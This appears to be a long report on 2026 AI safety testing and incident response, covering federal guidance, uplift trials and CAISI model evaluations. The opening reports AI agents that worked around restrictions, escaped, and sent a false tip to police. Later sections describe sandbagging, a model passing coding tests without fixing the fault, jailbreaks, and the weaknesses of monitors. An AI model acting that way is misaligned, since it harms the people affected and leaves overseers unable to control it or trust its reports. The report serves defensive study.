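*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, reports that the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later objected that Anthropic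 had taken two months to discover and report it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) says that Google and Meta also reported escapes that summer, and that many researchers at the companies thought there might have been hundreds or thousands more. Government testers had the same trouble when UK AISI's July tests led to 19 unauthorized actions. Some of these evaluations were meant to find out whether a model was dangerous, so the testers had good reason to expect a capable agent and prepare for one.

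### The practices for incident readiness

In October 2026 the institute, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, divided into five stages, for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
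| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit the damage and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits or security measures set by its operator. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition and was also an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The false police tip involved no break-in, which shows why the agencies wanted a separate category. A successful hijacking generally isn't a control incident, because the attacker gave the agent instructions. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident but doesn't become one. If the hospital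 discovered a working password to its live records in the trial system before any agent used it, that would be a near-miss.

Much of the preparation is standard computer security, applied on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, use each machine once and then discard it, and block channels through which separate agents could coordinate. They should pay special attention to any way an agent could copy a model's parameters. They should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and should rehearse doing so.

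The agencies want both people and AI systems to try to defeat the controls before developers put them into use. Because an AI agent could go beyond its task during such a test, the agencies advise using AI systems only where this couldn't harm critical systems.

Johnson reported that the guidance warns developers not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor their agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress that relying solely on AI monitors was close to normal practice, because agents produce more data than people can read. Security experts CyberScoop consulted preferred a mixture of human oversight, technical limits and AI monitors. That seems safest, because a fixed block on network traffic still works when a monitor fails to recognize an attack.

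The guidance also asks executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. This would be useful when a launch is near and the engineers who want to stop a test have less authority than the people who want to finish it. The guidance recommends independent auditors as well. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. Those firms probably know more about break-ins, while the nonprofits have more experience working out why an agent did something. An investigation like the one at OpenAI needs both kinds of knowledge.

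The practices have two weaknesses. First, each developer is to set its own scale for incident severity, and the agencies leave a common scale to future work, so two companies could grade the same event differently. Second, the practices are voluntary, and the institute can't make a developer report an incident or keep a model offline after one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst, but that would also depend on the companies' cooperation.

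NIST is also working on incidents outside the testing lab. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which covered attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. Future work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers and users are each responsible for. The hospital would need those responsibilities to be clear if its agent misdirected results after a supplier's update, because it might otherwise assume that the supplier was already investigating.

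### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The institute had begun a broader program for agents on 17 February 2026, before the summer's incidents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three parts. NIST will help industry develop standards for agents and will promote American leadership in the international bodies that adopt them. It will support open-source protocols, shared rules that let agents from different companies work with each other and with outside services. It will also research agents' security and identity.

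The initiative is mainly meant to get more people to use agents. NIST was concerned that without reliable agents and common protocols, companies would build incompatible systems and customers would hesitate to use them. GovCIO Media's *As agentic AI emerges NIST rethinks how standards keep up* reported that Stevie Bergman, the institute's head of applied systems, said in May that adopters need to be able to evaluate which system suits their own uses. The hospital choosing among three agents needs to make that kind of evaluation.

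The work on identity could also make testing safer. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory asked for comments by 2 April on a paper about identifying agents and controlling what they are authorized to do. If test agents carried a reliable identifier, a website that received a strange request could see that it came from an evaluation and contact the company responsible. The Philadelphia police might then have learned much sooner where their false tip came from. The network would have to attach the identifier, because an agent relied on to identify itself could hide its identity.

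## Testing for dangerous capabilities and for the strength of safeguards

To test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, testers have to choose a safer task that resembles building one, because they can't let anyone build the weapon itself. They then have to decide how much they can infer from the result about the real danger.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as NIST AI 800-1, addresses the developer's part in this work. It covers misuse, the deliberate use of a model to harm public safety or national security, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It would cover a gang's use of a model to break into a hospital's network, but not a coding agent accidentally sending results to the wrong patients.

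AI 800-1 is still a draft. The institute released the second version in January 2025, and President Trump revoked one of its legal foundations, Executive Order 14110, the same month. The institute invited comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, but its list of releases up to December 2026 includes no final version. The institute advised developers to anticipate harms before training a model, which fits its 2024 mandate better than its later focus on "demonstrable risks". Even a final version would be voluntary, and the institute can't stop the release of a model that shows dangerous capabilities in any of the tests described here.

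### From a feared harm to a test

Developers start with a threat profile, which describes the attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, how a model could help with each task, and the resulting harm. For the hospital, the attacker might be a criminal gang that wants to lock the patient records and demand a ransom. Developers would need a separate profile for a foreign state's hackers, who have more money and skill and may want something other than a ransom.

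For chemical and biological weapons, the draft gives three sample profiles of non-state attackers: an organized violent group with some funding and possibly access to a laboratory, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. A model that explains the basics of laboratory work would help those with little expertise most and the trained scientist hardly at all.

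Next, developers look for the tasks where a model's help would make the most difference. Suppose the gang must complete four tasks, with chances of success of 80, 80, 10 and 50 percent. Its chance of completing all four is

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 3.2 percent.

If a model made the first task certain to succeed, the gang's overall chance would rise only to 4 percent. If the model instead raised the third task from 10 to 40 percent, the overall chance would rise to 12.8 percent. The third task is therefore the one to test. This assumes that the tasks succeed or fail independently and that the developer knows roughly where attackers fail, which is often the hardest thing to find out. For some weapons, the greatest obstacle is getting the materials, and a model may not help much with that.

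The testers then need a proxy task they can run safely. The draft groups possible tasks by how closely they match the real misuse.

| Test task | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorized attempt to break into a real network | Fairly direct conclusions about the danger |
| Safe proxy | Making a harmless biological agent that has similar properties to a dangerous one | Similar conclusions, if both need the same skills |
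| Subtask | One especially hard step of a longer procedure | Failure suggests the whole procedure is out of reach, but success leaves the other steps open |
| Task needing similar skills | Ordinary laboratory work with the model's help | Rough estimates, or a comparison between models |
| Much simpler task | Finding a security flaw in a few lines of code | Failure is reassuring, but success shows little |

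Simpler tasks are useful because they cost less to run. The institute advised developers to begin with automated tests and move on to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. A model that can't find a flaw in a few lines of code is unlikely to be able to break into a hospital's network, so testers don't need to build a copy of the network to test it.

Testers also need something to compare a score with. The draft focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do with search engines, existing software and older models. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is already available. But it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If five successive models each raise the gang's chance of success by 4 percentage points over the previous model, no single increase may look alarming,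 but together they add 20 points. Testers can avoid this by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

Before running the test, the developer should decide what result would cause concern and how it would respond. The draft advises developers to plan safeguards for each dangerous capability they expect, and to plan what they will do if measurements show those safeguards aren't enough. It lets each developer decide how much risk to tolerate. A developer that waits for the result before choosing a threshold will be tempted to choose one that its model passes, especially if it has already announced a launch date.

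The developer would also choose the threats and judge its own results. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, asked the institute to give more weight to independent experts in the relevant fields. These experts could object to a weak proxy before anyone knew whether it favoured the developer.

### How an uplift trial works

Many attackers would use a model as an assistant and do part of the work themselves. To measure how much the model helps them, researchers run uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. NIST SP 2400-801, a draft on how to evaluate uplift, came out on 24 November 2026. The institute is taking comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

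Participants in a trial should resemble the attacker in the threat profile. Researchers often recruit novices, because the fear is that AI will give untrained people abilities that used to take years to learn. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial limited to novices could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

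Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that the groups are likely to have similar skill and motivation. The control group usually has the internet but no AI. If researchers let the control group use last year's model, they would measure only how much more the new model helps than the old one.

Researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance. They can count only the people who complete the whole task, which gives a clear result, but they learn little if almost everyone fails. Counting the steps each person completes gives more information, but it can overstate the danger because an attacker must finish every step to have a weapon.

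Suppose 100 people try to break into a copy of the hospital's network with a model's help, and 100 others try without it. Of those with the model, 40 succeed, against 25 of those without. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and its margin of error comes from the luck in both groups:

- variance with the model: 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100 = 0.0024
- variance without the model: 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100 = 0.0019
- standard error of the difference: √(0.0024 + 0.0019) = 0.065
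- 95 percent margin: 1.96 × 0.065 = 0.128, or about 13 points

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 2 to 28 points. The model probably helps, but the trial can't establish whether it helps a little or a lot. If the developer had decided that an uplift of 10 points would require stronger safeguards, the true figure could be above or below that threshold. The developer should have decided before the trial whether to act when the best estimate exceeds the threshold, or whenever the trial can't rule out that the true figure exceeds it. The stricter rule makes sense for a severe harm, and it gives developers a reason to run larger trials. Reducing the margin of error to plus or minus 5 points would take about 660 people in each group.

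An increase measured in percentage points can also mislead when success is rare. A rise in the success rate from 1 to 3 percent is only two points, but it would triple the number of successful attacks if the same number of people tried. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the tripling is the more important figure.

### What can go wrong in a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts four kinds of validity from social science to these trials.

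A study is statistically valid if its data justify its conclusion about the size of the effect. With ten people in each group instead of 100, the hospital trial's margin of error would be about 40 percentage points, so the researchers could miss a large uplift.

Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference between the groups. If members of the control group secretly use AI, the trial will underestimate the uplift. People may also drop out of one group more than the other, perhaps because working without help is frustrating, and those who stay may be unusually able.

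Construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, is as much a problem for uplift trials as for benchmarks. A written plan that impresses an expert may still fail in the laboratory, so plans alone are poor evidence that someone could make a weapon.

External validity is whether a trial's result would hold for other people, places and models. Volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker would. Developers may also have released a better model by the time the researchers publish.

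Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, that other people should be able to see, check and repeat the work. This is often impossible. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 experts about the difficulties of uplift studies, found that results often remain unpublished or appear without details of the method. There are good reasons to withhold parts of a biological protocol, but those reasons don't apply to the number of participants, the access each group had or the number of people who dropped out.

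### A laboratory trial from 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. As a safe proxy, the researchers used a virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells.

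The researchers put 76 people in a control group that could use search engines, videos and other online resources but not AI. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone worked alone, and nobody received written instructions for the experiments. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

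Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if AI at least tripled the success rate, from about 7 to about 20 percent.

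Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this is weaker evidence because attendance might depend on how well the work was going. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a firm result.

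This study had some of the problems described above. Four members of the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, although the researchers had blocked it on the study's computers and network. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions. Another 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures in the main analysis.

The models had looked far more capable on written tests than in the trial. A note by one of the trial's researchers, published by METR (2026), points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helped people with tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than both novices with only the internet and experts.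 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group across eight sets of tasks.

These findings are compatible, since knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Participants in Active Site's trial also had to handle equipment and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. The models also made mistakes on the task that required designing genetic material. So a high score on a biology benchmark is a reason to run a laboratory trial, but it can't replace one.

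The trial is also not good evidence that models on sale in December 2026 are safe, because developers have released several generations since it ended. It took eight weeks, but the executive order of June 2026 gives the government at most 30 days with an unreleased model. Testers would have to run such a trial on an earlier checkpoint or a similar model that is already available, and then argue that the result applies to the unreleased model.

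### Why a low score doesn't prove inability

A model can fail a test because the testers didn't bring out its full capabilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore advised evaluators to adjust the instructions, add software tools and, if necessary, train the model further on the kind of task they are testing. This work, called elicitation, is expensive. If an attacker could put more effort into elicitation than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the score.

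Weak testing software is a common cause of low scores on capability tests. A model that could move through a hospital's network may fail if the software cuts off long outputs or doesn't let the model run its own programs. An attacker who noticed the problem could fix it in an afternoon, so the low score would understate the danger.

Testing with too few attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of breaking into the copied network on each attempt. Evaluators who let it try ten times have only a 26 percent chance of seeing it succeed (1 − 0.97¹⁰). An attacker who let it try 200 times would almost certainly succeed. This matters most for hacking, where attempts can cost little and an attacker can easily tell which one worked. In a laboratory, each attempt may take weeks and use up materials, so a 3 percent chance is less useful to an attacker.

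Evaluators can check whether they gave a model too small a budget by plotting its score against the number of attempts or the reasoning time allowed. If doubling either one still raises the score noticeably, they haven't found the model's limit. A flat curve suggests that they have, but only for the tools and instructions they used.

A model may also perform below its ability on a test without disclosing it, which researchers often call sandbagging. Suppose a model's training has made it avoid anything that looks like an attack. If testers told it to break into the copied network, it might try a few weak methods and report that it found no way in, even though it was capable of a much stronger attempt.

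Tests of weapons knowledge or hacking seem likely to understate a model's ability, since they involve tasks that its developer trained it to refuse. If the model openly refuses, evaluators know that they haven't measured its ability, but if it quietly gives a poor answer, they may record that answer as the best it can do. An attacker who presents the same task as harmless schoolwork may get a better one.

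To check whether a model is underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities, evaluators can give it equally difficult tasks with and without a dangerous purpose and see whether the scores differ. They can also train the model briefly on the task, because a sudden large improvement suggests that it already had most of the ability. Neither check is conclusive. In the comparison, tasks that look equally hard to people may not be equally hard for the model, and a model that underperforms on both would pass.

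Uplift trials have an elicitation problem of their own, because they measure only what the participants got out of a model. Everyone in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in using AI before the groups were formed, whereas an attacker might have used such models every day for years.

### How much protection a safeguard gives

When a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can still release it if the safeguards are strong enough. Judging their strength means estimating how much time, skill and money an attacker would need to get past them, and how much dangerous help the attacker would then receive. In the draft, the institute describes safeguards as often "underdeveloped and brittle" and warns that few methods exist for testing whether they are adequate in real conditions.

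To estimate the effort, a developer hires a red team and gives it a specific goal. The team should have at least as much information about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should protect the team's members from being sued or banned for trying. If the team has less time or expertise than the attacker in the threat profile, the developer can compensate by making the task easier, for example by giving the team more access to the model. The developer should record these conditions along with the result.

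Suppose a red team works for 3,000 hours and finds no way past the filters. If bypasses turn up at a steady average rate, the rule of three from the first section implies, with 95 percent confidence, that people like these testers need at least 1,000 hours on average to find one. Filters that strong would probably stop a lone attacker who has a few weeks. But if 5,000 people with similar skills each tried for an hour, together they could be expected to find as many as five bypasses.

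The first person to find a bypass may publish it, and then the next attacker needs minutes instead of months. The institute therefore advised developers to consider how a bypass might become public and how quickly they could fix it. A filter that takes 1,000 hours to beat and a day to repair may protect people better than one that takes 2,000 hours to beat and can't be repaired.

How much help gets past the safeguards also matters. A bypass might unlock a single vague answer or give an attacker full use of the model for as long as they like. An uplift trial could measure this by adding a third group that uses the model with its safeguards on. Suppose 28 of 100 people in that group break into the copied network, compared with 40 of 100 who use the model without safeguards and 25 of 100 who have no model. The best estimate is that the safeguards removed 12 of the 15 percentage points of uplift.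 However, the margin of error on those 12 points is about 13, so a trial of this size couldn't confirm that the safeguards helped at all. Developers need red-teaming partly because uplift trials large enough to compare safeguards would be expensive.

A filter can also block legitimate work. A hospital's security staff might need a model to explain how an attack works so they can stop it, and its biologists might need help with ordinary viruses. A developer could make its safeguards look excellent by having the model refuse nearly everything, so a useful report would include the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

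Testing the filters on a developer's website reveals little about an open-weight model. People who download the model can run it without the filters or retrain it, so testers should assume that a capable attacker has the model without safeguards.

After these tests, the developer has to judge the remaining risk. The draft suggests leaving a margin of safety in case the danger is greater than the tests indicated. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain, since attackers will keep learning after the tests end. If the risk is still too high, the developer can add safeguards, delay the release or offer the model to fewer people. The developer makes that decision because the institute has no authority to do so.

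### What testers need from the security agencies

Although developers usually know more than the government about their models, the government knows more about the people who might misuse them. In AI 800-1, the institute noted that government bodies have sensitive information about threat actors, past incidents and new kinds of attack. This information is most useful at the start of testing. For example, if an intelligence agency knows that would-be attackers keep failing at one particular step, the test should cover that step.

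Different agencies have different parts of this knowledge:

- **Hacking:** the NSA, which now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, knows about foreign hackers and also runs the classified benchmark for covered frontier models. CISA knows how attackers have broken into hospitals, utilities and government offices.
- **Nuclear weapons:** the Department of Energy and its national laboratories hold the design information, most of which is secret. A developer's own staff often can't tell whether a model's answer on the subject is correct.
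- **Chemical and biological weapons:** the defense, homeland security and health departments have relevant specialists, and law enforcement agencies know about past plots.

The institute can bring these specialists together through the TRAINS task force, but much of the testing can remain unclassified. Cleared specialists could choose a harmless proxy task that requires the same skills as making the real weapon, and researchers without clearance could run the trial. The researchers wouldn't need to know which secret fact made the proxy a good one, although outsiders would have to trust the specialists' choice.

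The institute advised developers to prepare detailed chemical and biological threat profiles mainly for models that might give attackers abilities no existing model provides. For a weaker model, comparing it with similar models already in use may be enough. That would free the few specialists with security clearances to work on the strongest models.

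## What the institute's published evaluations found

The institute has published eight reports on how particular models did in its tests. The two from late 2024 cover American models, and the six since then cover Chinese ones. A report may influence buyers, other governments and the developer, but it can't stop a release.

### From 2024 to 2025

In late 2024 the institute and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. Both companies gave access voluntarily. The testers assessed each model's skills in biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with earlier models. Developers have since released many stronger models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. However, NIST's list of the institute's publications includes no later report on pre-release testing of an American model.

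In autumn 2025, the institute evaluated the open-weight models R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to GovConExec's *NIST Review*, the institute ran 19 benchmarks in areas such as software engineering and hacking, and compared the models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned that security flaws and censorship in the models might pose risks to application developers, consumers and national security.

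That November, the institute tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software, science and mathematics. It judged the model to be the most capable from China at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

### The four evaluations of 2026

| Model and date of report | What the institute tested | Main comparison models | Main result |
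|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics and cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2, 17 July | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar overall to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and in hacking to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
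| Kimi K3, 23 July, with UK AISI | Hacking | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | Far below the best US models, but above GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3, 17 September | Hacking | Other open-weight models | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

The fullest of these reports is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The institute downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. It accessed the American models through cloud services, with the developers' filters switched off for the capability tests. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 properly.

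The hardest hacking test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software the Chrome browser uses to run programs on web pages. A model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it, and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. More powerful exploits earn more points. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the points, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

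Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended heavily on how the testers phrased their requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which called for similar skills without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker who leaves out the purpose could therefore get a lot of help. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. That test measured the detail of the answers but not their accuracy, so it can't show how useful they would be to someone making a weapon.

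None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When the institute used software to develop new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI described the safeguard results as a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because people who download a model can remove its trained refusals. The institute didn't test a version with the refusals removed.

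Moonshot released Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

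The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had a deliberately built route through the network, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack could be much harder.

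A model's score can also change between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in its own report but 24 percent in the Kimi K3 assessment, which doesn't explain the change. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of both GLM-5.2 scores, but the three-point difference is about a third of its lead.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 had taken that position from GLM-5.2 less than two months earlier.

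### Where the figure of 8 months comes from

In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that the model's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". The claim starts from scores like these:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
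| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Combined capability score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

To get the combined score, the institute used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. In this method, as in the simple mixed model described earlier, the chance of success depends on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. The institute collected the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted those results, giving each of the five subject areas equal weight.

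On the reports' scale, each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds are 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance and Opus 4.6 about a 76 percent chance.

The institute then plotted the scores against release dates and drew a straight trend line through each country's frontier models. For the report on GLM-5.2, the institute counted a model as frontier if it was more capable than every earlier model from the same country. The American line was about 8 months ahead of the Chinese one. Individual models showed a similar gap, with DeepSeek V4 performing much like GPT-5, which had come out about 8 months earlier.

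The uncertainty from chance is small. If GPT-5.5 marks the American frontier in April 2026, a gap of 460 points over 8 months means the frontier rose by about 58 points a month. The margin of error on DeepSeek V4's score is 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that rate.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The institute has the better case, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included PortBench, which isn't public, and a part of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders may have seen. V4 did comparatively badly on both, as one would expect if public benchmarks had overstated its ability. But these two benchmarks may also just test things that DeepSeek's developers had worked on less.

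A single ability score also hides how much a model's performance varies by area. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks in the report but was far behind in hacking. Each area has equal weight, so abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of the total, even though ARC-AGI-2 was the only current benchmark for it. A hospital that wants an agent to repair software would learn more from PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified than from the overall lag. Even those scores apply to a fixed budget, and a larger budget might produce better results.

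The report on GLM-5.2 shows how sensitive the method can be. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 took eight of the same benchmarks and scored within about two points of each other on seven. Yet the institute matched DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out about four months after GPT-5. GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher on the eighth benchmark, a set of hacking puzzles, but the institute had also changed which benchmarks it used, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind its American counterpart at release, but the two reports alone don't establish that China had narrowed the gap by two months. Neither report's table of scores includes GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, so readers can't easily check the matches.

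Small details of the setup can change a model's score. The institute used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between most of the models on those tests.

Other organizations have estimated the lag only for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. The institute's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implies a lag of about four months, at the low end of the 4-to-7-month range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate index from the research organization Epoch AI and got 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. These estimates support a lag of several months in hacking, but they can't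 confirm the overall figure of 8 months.

The lag also depends on which American models are included. The DeepSeek V4 report compared only publicly released models, while the GLM-5.2 report included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. Developers may have stronger models that they use only internally. A lag in release dates doesn't mean that a Chinese company will match GPT-5.5 eight months after its release.

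### Why so few reports on American models?

The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but had published only five of its eight reports. One report can cover several evaluations, so these counts aren't strictly comparable, but most of the institute's findings on American models clearly remain private. A reader who relied on the published reports might conclude that weak safeguards are mainly a Chinese problem, without knowing what the institute had found in American models before their release.

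There are practical reasons for the difference. Anyone can download an open-weight model, test it and publish the results, whereas American developers give the institute early access to their models voluntarily. If the institute published every weakness it found, developers might stop, and it would lose access to the models it most needs to test. Publishing a flaw before it is repaired could also help attackers.

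The published reports also contain some unflattering results for American companies. According to the reports, Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than any Chinese model tested by July 2026, at least with its filters off. In its research on cheating, the institute named the OpenAI model that passed coding tests without fixing the fault. NIST said that several frontier AI companies had joined the institute in publishing the results of the competition to hijack agents.

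These are reasonable grounds for keeping some details private, but not for saying nothing about a test. Publishing a flaw does much less harm once the developer has repaired it. The institute could also disclose which version of a model it tested, when, and for which dangers, without giving the results. Outsiders would then know whether a model on sale had been through a government test, which they now mostly depend on the developer to tell them.

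### Safety findings and trade competition

The 2025 DeepSeek announcement mixed safety with trade. NIST presented both vulnerability to agent hijacking, which endangers anyone who uses the agent, and adoption, which measures a product's popularity, as ways in which DeepSeek lagged behind American companies. When the Kimi K3 assessment came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick posted that it showed the United States still led in frontier AI. The assessment also found that the model, which was about to become freely downloadable, could sometimes attack a company network without human help, and this finding was at least as important for safety.

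The institute can reply that buyers need these comparisons and that competition with China is now part of its mandate. Censorship matters to a company whose customers rely on a model's answers, and low cost can also make a model more attractive to attackers. The institute has also published results that favour a Chinese company. It criticized DeepSeek's older models on cost in 2025, but in May 2026 it found that the company's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

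That range makes sense given how the two companies charge. They set prices per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored text read again | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text written | $3.48 | $4.50 |

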